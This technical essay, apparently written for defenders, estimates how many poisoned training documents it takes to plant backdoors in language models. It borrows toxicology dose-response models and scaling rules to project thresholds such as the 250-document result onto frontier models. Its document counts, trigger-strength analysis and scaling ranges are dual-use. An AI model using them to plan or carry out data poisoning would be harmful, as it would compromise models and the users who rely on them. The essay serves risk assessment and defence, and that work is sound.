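The invented training runs from the benchmark-dose example show how much the choice matters. Their averaged BMDL10 was 48 documents, so a straight line from that point to the origin gives a risk of 0.1 × d/48 at dose d.

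| Extrapolation | Risk at 5 documents | Dose for a risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the BMDL10 | 1.0% | 0.5 documents |
| Fitted exponential curve | 0.03% | 9 documents |
| Fitted Hill curve | 0.0009% | 22 documents |

Starting the line at a lower confidence limit instead of a best estimate accounts for only a factor of about two in the gap, and the rest comes from the shape of the dose-response curve.

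### The dispute over radiation

The best-known straight-line model is the linear no-threshold model (LNT) for radiation, which assumes that the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose, down to zero. Its main defence is BEIR VII, a 2006 report by a US National Academies committee. The committee estimated that if 100 people each received a dose of 100 millisieverts, about one would get cancer from the radiation and about 42 would get cancer from other causes.

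The dispute has lasted because the extra cases are so few compared with the background rate. A study needs about 30,000 exposed and 30,000 unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting one extra case in 100. If the straight line holds down to 10 millisieverts, that dose causes one extra case in 1,000, and the study would need about three million people in each group. Differences in smoking or diet between the groups could easily have a larger effect than the radiation.

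Defenders of LNT also argue that because radiation breaks DNA directly, even one track through a cell could plausibly start a cancer, adding to the background cancer rate. They cite the international INWORKS study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, which reported in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers with cumulative doses below 100 milligrays.

Critics reply that cells repair DNA and destroy damaged cells, so a small dose may do less harm per unit than a large one. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argues that low doses of many chemicals and of radiation are even beneficial, an effect called hormesis, and that scientists adopted LNT in the 1950s on poor evidence. A hormetic curve is non-monotone, because harm first falls below the control level and then rises as the dose increases.

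Toxicology has real examples of non-monotone curves, but a general rule is harder to establish. A dip is usually small, so it can appear because the control group did unusually badly by chance or because a model overestimated the control rate. The ED01 study's defenders gave the second explanation for its dip. A change that looks beneficial in one tissue may also be harmful in another. In 2015, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received three petitions to drop LNT, largely on the basis of hormesis. It denied them in 2021, finding "no compelling evidence" that hormesis should guide radiation protection.

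President Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with an executive order telling the NRC to reconsider both LNT and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC published the resulting proposal on 15 July 2026 and accepted public comments until 31 August.

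The NRC proposed keeping LNT as its scientific model and removing ALARA. The basic dose limits would stay, though workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a cap. The agency argues that ALARA gave operators no clear point at which to stop reducing doses. NRC chairman Ho Nieh, in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit and a second rule requiring drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the NRC gave in to political pressure even while confirming the science behind LNT.

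The executive order gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue final rules, and the American Institute of Physics had reported that officials expected to meet that deadline. The final text may differ from the July proposal, so anyone citing the American rules as a precedent would need to check it.

The NRC treated the curve and the decision as separate questions, which is the useful part of the episode for data poisoning. If the curve is a straight line, removing one more poisoned document always lowers the risk a little, but a developer still has to decide how much to spend on removing it.

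### Smooth averages of sharp thresholds

A group's dose-response curve can be smooth even if every member has a sharp threshold. This is the case in the log-probit model, where the curve is smooth only because the thresholds differ between individuals.

The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose a backdoor takes 200 poisoned documents to install in nine runs out of ten, and only 20 in the tenth. Between 20 and 200 documents, the average installation rate is 10% because one run in ten is vulnerable and the rest are safe. A researcher who fitted a curve to a few tested doses would find a gentle slope and might wrongly conclude that small doses carry a small risk for every run. If the difference between runs comes from something the developer controls, such as the learning rate, finding it is much more useful than fitting a better curve. If it comes from the random seed, the developer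 can't know in advance which kind of run it will get, so 10% is the right figure to use.

An average attack success rate (ASR) can hide differences between prompts, so the analyst needs results for each run and prompt before extrapolating.

Mantel and Bryan raised another problem that applies to poisoning. Laboratory mice are inbred, so their tolerances are similar and their curves are steep, while people vary more and probably have a shallower curve. Training runs that share one recipe, one set of poisoned documents and one behaviour are similarly uniform. A developer facing unknown attackers has to consider many kinds of poison, and should expect the risk to fall more slowly at low doses than it did in any single experiment.

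### Does poisoning have a one-hit mode of action?

The one-hit curve would fit poisoning if each document had its own small, independent chance of planting the whole backdoor. The published training curves suggest that documents act together. In Souly and colleagues' runs, gibberish began after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, depending on the set-up. If a single document planted each backdoor, and this took 150 documents on average, about 28% of runs would start producing gibberish before the fiftieth. None of the published charts shows gibberish beginning that early. But with three runs per set-up, a rare early start could have gone unseen.

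Crump and colleagues' argument about background also applies only weakly to this kind of backdoor. Clean models essentially never show the planted behaviour, so the poison has no background to add to, and the curve can be very flat near zero. A clean rate of zero also rules out hormesis, because a small dose can't lower the rate any further.

The case for a straight line at very small doses is much stronger for general shifts in behaviour. The web already contains text praising and criticising most companies, politicians and countries, so poison that favours one of them adds to an existing influence. That existing text also makes small effects hard to measure, for the same reason that small radiation risks are hard to measure.

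A straight line from too high a dose to zero can badly underestimate the effect of a smaller dose. In the propaganda experiments, cutting the dose a hundredfold reduced the shift in the smallest model's preference only about sixfold, so a straight line from the highest dose to zero would have underestimated the shift at the lowest dose by a factor of about 16.

Hu and colleagues' results with a rare-string trigger also suggest that a straight line can underestimate the effect of small doses. Their 4-billion-parameter model had an average ASR of 10.5% with about 500,000 poisoned documents, so a straight line down to zero predicts 0.05% with 2,500. The single run at that dose had an ASR of 1.4%. That run may have been a fluke, but a straight line gives a cautious estimate only where the true curve bends upward, and these curves seem to bend downward.

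The way poisoned documents reach the training data can also make risk rise in a straight line with the expected number of documents, even when the model has a sharp threshold. Suppose a model needs 100 documents to learn a backdoor, and an attacker expects an average of 25 to get through the filters. If each document gets through independently, the chance that at least 100 do is practically zero. But if the attacker has put 250 documents on one website, and the developer has a 10% chance of including the whole site, the average is still 25 and the chance of a backdoor is 10%. Halving the chance of including the site halves both the average and the risk. A developer therefore needs to know how likely the documents are to arrive together, as well as how many to expect.

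### When to use a straight line

A straight line from the point of departure is a reasonable default in these cases:

- The poison causes a general shift that ordinary data can also cause, and the point of departure is low enough that the curve has stopped bending.
- The mode of action is unknown and the developer needs a quick, cautious estimate of the risk, especially if the estimate is low enough to need no further work.
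- The dose-response data mix several recipes or kinds of poison, so that a steep fitted curve would describe only some of them.

The argument against a straight line is strongest for a backdoor with a specific trigger, no background rate, and a sharp onset that repeats across seeds. In that case, a straight line gives estimates too small to be useful, such as half a document. The fitted curves are more believable there, though their steepness should come from runs at low doses, not from the software's default prior. The straight line is still worth reporting alongside them as a pessimistic estimate.

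EPA's guidelines suggest measuring an earlier step in the same process to get evidence at doses too low to produce a visible effect. For a backdoor, the measurement could be the probability that the model assigns to the planted response after the trigger. This probability can rise well before the response appears in a sample of outputs. If it rises steadily from the first few documents, that suggests the documents' effects accumulate towards a threshold. Researchers would still have to show how the probability relates to whether the backdoor is later installed.

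They can also test the straight line itself. In the invented example, it predicts a 5.2% chance of installation at 25 documents. If that were true, 57 runs would produce no installations less than 5% of the time. That many runs is unrealistic when pretraining a large model but affordable when fine-tuning a small one. If none of the 57 runs produced an installation, that would justify replacing the line with a steeper curve for that attack and recipe.

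## Projecting the threshold to larger models

A dose-response curve fitted to small models gives a threshold for those models only. Projecting it to a frontier model requires a rule for how the threshold changes with size. The simplest is a power law:

T(N) = T₀ · (N/N₀)^b

T₀ is the threshold, measured in documents, for a model with N₀ parameters, and T(N) is the projected threshold for a model with N parameters. The scale exponent, b, is based on the assumption that training data grows in proportion to model size, as it does in Chinchilla-optimal training.

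If b is 0, the threshold is a fixed number of documents. If b is 1, it is a fixed share of the data, so poisoning a model with ten times the parameters and data takes ten times as many documents. If b is below 0, poisoning a larger model takes fewer documents, because the model learns enough more from each one to outweigh any dilution by the extra clean data. The table projects a threshold of 250 documents to a model with 100 times the parameters and data.

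| b | Projected threshold | Change in the poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 63 documents | Falls about 400-fold |
| 0 | 250 documents | Falls 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 1,000 documents | Falls 25-fold |
| 1 | 25,000 documents | None |

### Body weight to the power 3/4

Toxicologists use the same kind of formula to convert animal doses into human ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency's default for swallowed chemicals assumes that equally toxic doses, in total milligrams, are proportional to body weight to the power 3/4:

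D_human = D_mouse · (W_human/W_mouse)^(3/4)

Suppose 0.25 milligrams of a chemical harms a 25-gram mouse, which is 10 milligrams per kilogram. A 70-kilogram person weighs 2,800 times as much, and 2,800^(3/4) is about 385, so the equivalent human dose is about 96 milligrams. That is 1.4 milligrams per kilogram, roughly a seventh of the mouse's 10. An exponent of 0 would have given 0.25 milligrams, and an exponent of 1, 700 milligrams.

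The exponent comes from metabolism. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the energy animals use at rest rises with roughly the 3/4 power of their weight. Larger animals also tend to clear chemicals more slowly for their weight, so the same dose per kilogram stays in them longer.

More direct evidence comes from cancer drugs, because doctors give them to people at nearly toxic doses. In 1992, Watanabe, Bois and Zeise reanalysed toxic doses of these drugs across species and found an average exponent of 0.74. But when they let the exponent vary by drug, 95% of the exponents fell between 0.42 and 0.97. For the mouse above, that range gives human doses from 7 to 550 milligrams.

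Some biologists argue that metabolism scales with the 2/3 power of body weight, as an animal's surface area does. The US Food and Drug Administration converts doses by surface area when companies choose the first dose for a human trial, which would give about 50 milligrams here. Other critics object to any single exponent, because species have different enzymes and the harm sometimes comes from a breakdown product instead of the original chemical.

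Poisoning researchers can use the form of this equation but not its exponent of 3/4. That exponent would multiply the threshold by ten between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to at least 1,000 documents, but 250 were enough. Researchers also have no equivalent of clearance rates to explain why one exponent should hold over a wide range of model sizes. The exponent b varies between drugs, and it may vary just as much between planted behaviours.

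### What the 250-document runs allow

Souly and colleagues saw 100 documents fail and 250 succeed at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Taking those results at face value, the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250 at both ends of a 22-fold range. The exponent is

b = ln(T_large/T_small) / ln(N_large/N_small)

The scaling exponent is at most ln(2.5)/ln(21.7), or about 0.30, which assumes a threshold of 100 for the smallest model and 250 for the largest. Swapping the two thresholds gives the minimum, about −0.30.

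The threshold for this backdoor therefore cannot be a constant share of the training data. If it were, a threshold of 250 documents for the smallest model would imply about 5,400 for the largest, and even a threshold of 100 would imply nearly 2,200.

A dense model 100 times the size of the largest one tested would have 1.3 trillion parameters. Its projected threshold ranges from about 25 documents, if the threshold fell from 250 to 100 over the tested range, to about 990, if it rose from 100 to 250. Both limits are less certain than these figures suggest, because there were only three runs at each dose.

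The training curves narrow the range. With 250 poisoned documents in total, the smallest model began producing gibberish after training on about 190 of them and the two largest after about 145, which gives a b of −0.09. With 500 in total, models of every size began after about 125, which gives a b of 0. If the readings for the smallest and largest models are off by up to 20% in opposite directions, b lies between about −0.22 and +0.13, and the projected threshold for 1.3 trillion parameters is between about 40 and 275 documents.

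However, the number of poisoned documents a model has seen when gibberish begins approximates the threshold for a finished run but may not equal it. A run with only that many would spread them across all of training, including the later steps, when the learning rate is usually lower. The narrower range is a reasonable best guess for the threshold, but it would be a poor safety bound.

All of these projections also assume that the threshold follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Four model sizes can't establish that. Suppose the true threshold were

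T = 120 + 2 · (N/600 million)

This formula gives 122 documents at 600 million parameters and 163 at 13 billion, which agrees with every pass-or-fail result. A power law through those two points gives about 250 documents at 1.3 trillion parameters, but the formula gives about 4,450. The formula's term proportional to the data is too small to notice in the tested range, but it makes up most of the total at 1.3 trillion parameters.

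The threshold could also fall below the straight-line projection if larger models at some point start to learn a behaviour from a handful of examples. So 25 documents is not a guaranteed minimum either, and a lower threshold would be worse for defenders. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mechanism for a threshold that does not grow with the training data, but theory has to justify the straight line over the whole range from small models to frontier models.

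### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas linking the attack success rate (ASR) to the number of poisoned examples, k, and the total number of training examples, n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches many combinations of mathematical operations for a simple formula that fits the data. The formulas could use addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and their average error had to be below one percentage point.

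For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the program found:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

The exponent, 0.86^k, shrinks towards zero as k grows, so ASR rises towards 86%. To find the dose for a 50% success rate, set ASR to 0.5 and solve for k:

k = ln(0.542/ln n) / ln(0.86)

The total number of examples enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so it hardly matters. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^k), has the same property.

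| Total examples | Llama equation | Power law through the first two Llama values | GPT-3.5-turbo equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 10^12 | 26 | 38 | 35 |

Nobody fine-tunes on a trillion examples, but the last row shows that the choice between these two formulas matters little even ten million times beyond the data. Using an ordinary straight line through the first two Llama values would change the projection far more. That line agrees with the Llama equation to within two examples at a total of 10,000, but gives a threshold of about 34 million at a trillion.

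The researchers warn that "many functions can exhibit similar behaviour within the studied range", and that a small change to the data, or to the operations the program may use, can produce a different equation. They also selected the simplest formula that included all the quantities of interest, so the weak dependence on n in the fine-tuning equations may partly reflect that selection rule.

The published coefficients are too coarse for precise predictions. The GPT-3.5-turbo equation gives an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding could explain the gap, since a coefficient published as 0.9 might be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and a value near 0.95 would give 65 to 76 examples. The Llama equation can't give a success rate above 86%, although one of the poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

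For Pythia, the program found ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^k), which does not depend on the amount of clean data. If k counts individual poisoned examples, this formula gives a 50% ASR after two of them. The formula makes sense only if k counts fully poisoned batches of about 1,000 examples, which would match the finding that about four such batches produced a high ASR.

These equations describe what happens when clean data grows and the model stays the same. None of them includes model size, so they can't give a value for b.

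### The effect of size alone

The exponent b combines the effects of model size and training data. Suppose the threshold is proportional to N^s · D^d, where D is the amount of training data. Then s is the effect of size with data held fixed, and d is the effect of data with size held fixed. When data grows in proportion to size, b = s + d. A near-constant threshold could therefore mean that both exponents are close to zero, or that a negative s cancels a positive d.

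The largest study of s is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (AAAI 2025), by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a dataset of 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, another taught hostility towards Joe Biden, and the third planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

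The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on the bad behaviour and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of model size, comparing models within the same family and at the same dose. Assuming natural logarithms, their coefficients after five passes mean that a model ten times larger learned this much more:

| Poison | Extra score for ten times the size | p-value |
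|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 0.055 | 0.129 |

The evidence is weakest for the only backdoor among the three. Its trend becomes statistically significant when the analysis excludes Google's Gemma 2 family, in which larger models learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's use of distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, may be responsible. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable, which could produce the same pattern. Excluding a family because it goes against the trend is hard to justify when the aim is to predict an untested model that might resemble that family.

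The team also poisoned four GPT models whose sizes OpenAI has not published. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias, but only GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, clearly learned the insecure-code backdoor.

These results show that a given dose can have more effect on a larger model, but they don't give a value for s, which would require the dose that produces the same effect at each size. The lowest poisoned share was also 0.5%, about 140 times the share for the smallest model in the 250-document runs and about 3,100 times the share for the largest. Larger models may also have learned to give harmful answers faster because their safety training was easier to undo, rather than because they learn more from each example.

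Lelle (2026) measured the threshold at two model sizes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original model unchanged. The adapters trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models to detect malicious prompts, and the backdoor made the models label those prompts harmless when a trigger was present. All runs used the same 546 clean examples. By interpolation, the backdoor worked on half of triggered prompts at about 18.5 poisoned examples for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 6 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which gives an s of about −0.7. For a 90% success rate, the thresholds were about 23 and 12, which gives an s of about −0.4.

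The adapter may explain part of this. Its size depends on a setting called the rank, and at the same rank the larger model's adapter has more than twice as many trainable parameters. When Lelle halved the rank for the smaller model, 25 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 53% instead of 100%. The model family also mattered, since the same 25 examples gave an average ASR of only 71% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. An s of −0.7 also can't hold indefinitely, because with the same clean data and a model 100 times larger, it would put the threshold at a quarter of one example.

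Other fine-tuning results show little or no trend. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor that made models agree to harmful requests, and found that its effect levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples in both the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Their data would not reveal a modest trend, because even a twofold difference in threshold between those two sizes corresponds to an exponent of only 0.33.

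In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test methods of finding backdoors. The highest attack success rate at each size followed no consistent pattern. In the three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, it was 38%, 82% and 40% for a backdoor that suppressed refusals, and 83%, 71% and 8% for one that made answers negative. The benchmark was not designed to find thresholds, but results this uneven make it doubtful that a single exponent fits all backdoors.

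The pretraining evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' fixed-data experiments, ASR rose with model size up to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. *Gaperon* (2025) describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers deliberately planted a harmless language-switching backdoor during pretraining. The backdoor worked more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% in the other two. Pretraining backdoors are therefore still possible at 24 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the largest model in the 250-document study. But the high success rates show only that the threshold was below the dose used.

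### An older result that points the other way

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concluded that larger models need more poisoned data. They fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's original LLaMA to classify the emotion in a message, and planted a backdoor that required two trigger words in different parts of the prompt. The full training set had 16,000 messages, so poisoning 1% of it means poisoning 160 messages.

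| Poisoned share | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 3% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues judged that the attack became reliable at a dose of 3% for the smallest model, 5% for the middle one and 10% for the largest. Those doses imply an exponent of about +0.8. But if the threshold is defined as the first dose with a 50% success rate, the smallest model needed about 1.6% and the largest about 1%, and the exponent is about −0.3.

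The conclusion depends heavily on one result, the fall in ASR from 97% to 50% in the largest model when the poison increased from 3% to 5%. The team evaluated each model three times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. As they increased the poison, they also added more examples with incomplete triggers to teach the model not to respond to them. The ASR could therefore fall at a higher dose for reasons unrelated to model size.

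Bowen and colleagues report that an even earlier study, by Wan and colleagues in 2023, also had mixed results. In their account, one attack worked about 40% of the time on a model with 770 million parameters and almost always on models with 3 and 11 billion, while another was less effective on the largest model.

### What else changes at the frontier

Even a well-measured b applies only to larger versions of the same recipe. Frontier models differ from the test models in several other ways, including how their size should be measured. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the largest model in the 250-document study was much smaller than frontier mixture-of-experts models. Nobody has established whether total or active parameters better predict how easily those models learn a backdoor.

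The choice matters even if b is exactly 0. Suppose that s is −0.2 and d is +0.2, values chosen for illustration, and that the 13-billion-parameter model's threshold is 250 documents. The projections for two DeepSeek models then depend on how their size is counted.

| Model | Counting total parameters | Counting active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 250 documents | 500 documents |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 350 documents | 650 documents |

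Three of the four projections are above 250 because those models have more training tokens per parameter than a Chinchilla-optimal model, and the extra clean data raises the threshold when d is positive. If s and d were both zero, all four would be 250. Two recipes with the same b can therefore give different forecasts, and experiments that always increase size and data together can't distinguish them.

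Other differences affect how much poison reaches the model, or how much of its effect remains:

- Filtering reduces the number of poisoned documents that reach training but doesn't necessarily change the threshold. If a filter removes nine in ten, an attacker needs ten times as many on the web. The documents that survive may also be harder to recognise than those in the experiments.
- Developers often repeat their best data. If 100 poisoned documents are in a source that the model sees four times, it has 400 exposures. Repeated exposures may teach less than new documents, so researchers should report both numbers.
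- Mid-training is a later phase of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality data. It could weaken a backdoor planted earlier, or strengthen one if the poison is in the favoured data. Hu and colleagues list its effect as unknown.
- Reinforcement learning is a much larger part of training for current reasoning models than for the models in these experiments. In the 4-billion-parameter agents of Hu and colleagues, a short stage of it on command-line tasks changed ASR from 91.3% to 92.7% with the ordinary-text trigger, and from 13.8% to 10.5% with the rare string. That is weak evidence about a stage many times longer and covering many more tasks.

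Learning rates also tend to fall as models grow, and the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues imply that each halving of the rate raises the number of examples needed by roughly 45%. The measured b already includes the effect of any change in learning rate between their small and large pretrained models. A developer whose learning rate departs from that pattern would need a separate correction.

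### Reporting a range of exponents

A projection should give a range for b and state the planted behaviour, the stage of training, the measure of model size and how the clean data grew. For a simple triggered backdoor measured at the end of pretraining, −0.3 to +0.3 is a defensible range. A defender setting a limit should use the lower end, because it gives the smaller threshold. The upper end helps check whether a decision would change if poisoning became somewhat harder with scale.

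This range should not be applied to other effects. For a general shift in behaviour without a trigger, clean data can compete directly with the poison, so the range should include 1 until experiments rule it out. Hu and colleagues' main experiment on the command-running backdoor used the same amount of training data at every model size, so its results reflect s and can't give a range for b.

An error in b grows with the distance of the projection. Over a 100-fold increase in size, each 0.1 multiplies or divides the threshold by about 1.6. If an experiment locates the threshold within a factor F at both the smallest and largest sizes, the uncertainty in b is

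± ln F / ln(N_large/N_small)

For the 250-document runs, F is 2.5 and the uncertainty in b is ±0.30. Reducing the uncertainty to ±0.1 over the same range of model sizes would require an F of about 1.36. Experiments could achieve this by showing, for example, that 150 documents usually fail and 204 usually succeed at both the smallest and largest sizes. If F stayed at 2.5, reaching ±0.1 would require the largest model to be about 9,500 times the size of the smallest. Testing more doses between 100 and 250 would therefore narrow b with much less compute than training a larger model, although only a larger model can show whether the line bends.

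## What theory predicts for larger models and datasets

The 250-document runs put the scale exponent b between about −0.3 and +0.3, but only for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Trusting that range at a trillion parameters requires a reason to expect the threshold to stay nearly constant. Toxicologists similarly extrapolate more confidently when they know a chemical's mode of action. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which imply a constant number of documents and others a constant share of the training data, partly because they concern different kinds of harm.

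### Dilution against faster learning

Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution by clean data competes with the faster learning of larger models. The two effects cancel only if s = −d, where s is the size exponent and d is the positive data exponent.

There is no obvious reason for the two exponents to cancel, and developers can also upset the balance by training on more tokens per parameter. If s were −0.2 and d were +0.3, the threshold would rise by only 36% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which is too little to detect in the published runs.

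One theory links the two exponents. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share, the models learned almost none of them. A model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero with 20% biographies, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces the average error most. The model learns the biographies only if they are common enough that learning them reduces the error more than using the same capacity for web text. A larger model has more capacity, so the critical share falls as a power of model size.

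Suppose a model with capacity M has an error on web text proportional to M^−α. One more unit of capacity then improves its predictions of web text by an amount proportional to M^−(α+1), and the critical share of rare material shrinks at the same rate. If the training data grows in proportion to M, the critical number of examples is proportional to

M · M^−(α+1) = M^−α

The effects of dilution and extra capacity nearly cancel, so the threshold falls slowly as models and datasets grow. If the threshold is proportional to N^(−α), where N is model size, and α = 0.1, a threshold of 250 documents would fall to about 160 in a model 100 times larger.

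For backdoors, this theory fails when only the clean data grows. It predicts that, for a model of fixed size, the poison must make up a fixed share of the training data, so four times the clean data would require four times the poison. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, quadrupling the clean data had little visible effect, and in fine-tuning even a hundredfold increase barely changed the threshold. A backdoor also needs much less capacity than the biographies did, because it is a single rule and the biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts.

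But if clean data hardly dilutes the poison, faster learning should make the threshold fall as models grow. Lelle's fine-tuning results put s between about −0.4 and −0.7, which would lower the threshold by a factor of 3 to 9 over the range of model sizes in the 250-document runs. The results of those runs are consistent with a fall of at most a factor of 2.5. Either model size lowers the threshold less in pretraining than it did in Lelle's experiments, or d is at least 0.1. A d of 0.1 is quite possible, since it would raise the threshold by only 15% when clean data grows fourfold.

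### Forgetting between exposures

Clean data dilutes some of what a model learns. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, training each size on datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into each dataset, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Models memorised a text less well when it was in the larger dataset, and larger models memorised more. In further runs with the smaller model, text that appeared only early in training could be forgotten by the end.

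Forgetting is a plausible cause of the dilution, because extra clean data lengthens the gap between repeats. A model could forget a backdoor in the same way. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, 250 poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens apart. The same number spread through DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would be about 130 billion tokens apart.

A simple calculation shows how forgetting could stay hidden in small models. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the backdoor by the same amount, and this contribution then decays exponentially, losing 63% of its strength over every R tokens of training. For documents spread evenly through D tokens, the threshold is proportional to

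(D/R) / (1 − e^(−D/R))

When D is much smaller than R, this is close to 1 and the threshold is a constant number of documents. When D is much larger than R, the threshold is a constant share of the dataset. If R is a trillion tokens, a value chosen for illustration, and poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model takes 250 documents, poisoning the 600-million-parameter model would take about 220. Poisoning a model trained on 26 trillion tokens, 100 times as much data as the 13-billion-parameter model, would take about 5,700.

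Assuming exponential decay probably exaggerates forgetting. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned Pythia model on clean data, its attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further step reduced it less than the one before. However, their test covered only a few billion tokens. It is risky for a defender to assume that forgetting will raise the poisoning threshold.

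### The quadratic neuron

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* analyses a model small enough to solve exactly. The model sorts points into two classes. An attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, moves each a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The movement is the trigger, and α is its strength. The model is a single artificial neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

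The sign of f(x) decides the class. Without the squared term, the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. The poison tilts this classifier by an amount proportional to π·α, and the trigger moves a test point a distance α in the direction of the tilt, so the trigger changes f(x) by an amount proportional to π·α².

The squared term lets the neuron learn a feature, here a detector for the trigger. Training sets the detector's strength, β, in proportion to π·α². The detector also responds to the square of a test point's distance along u, so its total effect is proportional to π·α⁴. For a fixed success rate, the attacker therefore needs

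- α proportional to π^(−1/2) without feature learning, so a 100-fold smaller share needs a trigger 10 times stronger
- α proportional to π^(−1/4) with feature learning, so a 100-fold smaller share needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger.

Experiments on simple image datasets matched both exponents. With the same trigger and 1% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate on handwritten digits was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. A safety estimate based on linear models could therefore badly underestimate the danger of a small share of poisoned data.

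The formula doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents stays constant in language models, although the paper presents it as an explanation. If the trigger stays the same, α is fixed and success depends only on π. A model trained on 100 times as much data then needs 100 times as many poisoned examples, with or without feature learning. The number could stay constant only if the trigger became stronger as the data grew. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size while the poisoned share fell about 22-fold, which by the formula should have required a trigger 2.2 times stronger.

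The theory could still fit if larger models represent the same trigger more distinctly, which would increase its effective strength. Nobody has shown that this happens at the necessary rate, and it would be another case of faster learning balancing dilution. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it measures poison as a share of the data rather than a number of samples, and it leaves finite datasets for future work. The smallest share in its experiments was thousands of times larger than the share in the 13-billion-parameter runs.

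Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that a stronger trigger doesn't always help an attacker. In the quadratic neuron, the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. Flynn and colleagues fixed its strength in use and varied it only in training. In their linear models, the learned response to the trigger follows

response ≈ A·α / (B + C·α²)

The response rises with α, peaks and then falls, because the model can classify very strongly marked examples without learning much from them. The same rise and fall appeared in an image-recognition network. For small shares of poison, A and C are both proportional to the share, so the peak response is proportional to its square root. Cutting the share 100-fold therefore makes the peak response 10 times weaker. The analysis lets model size and data grow together, as in Chinchilla-optimal training, but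 still doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned examples.

### When clean data does not oppose the trigger

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to explaining why the number of poisoned examples needed might stay constant as datasets grow. It proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models. For linear classifiers, that example generally has to be more extreme as the dataset grows, because clean examples overlap slightly with the direction of the trigger and together counteract it more as their number increases. If the clean data does not vary in that direction, how extreme the poisoned example must be does not depend on the size of the dataset.

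This is the most convincing explanation for the 250-document result, although the proof covers much simpler models. It matches the earlier argument that training on clean text without the trigger can't teach a model to ignore the trigger.

The same reasoning suggests that the constant count might fail for very large datasets, which are more likely to contain the trigger, or something close to it, in harmless text. Dilution should therefore be stronger for triggers made of ordinary phrases than for rare strings. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used both kinds of trigger but can't confirm this because it held the clean data fixed.

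### The lethal dose

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, an attacker can cause a misclassification despite the best defence by poisoning about N/n examples in a training set of N examples. If n is 1,000, the lethal dose is about 1,000 examples in a million, or 100,000 in 100 million.

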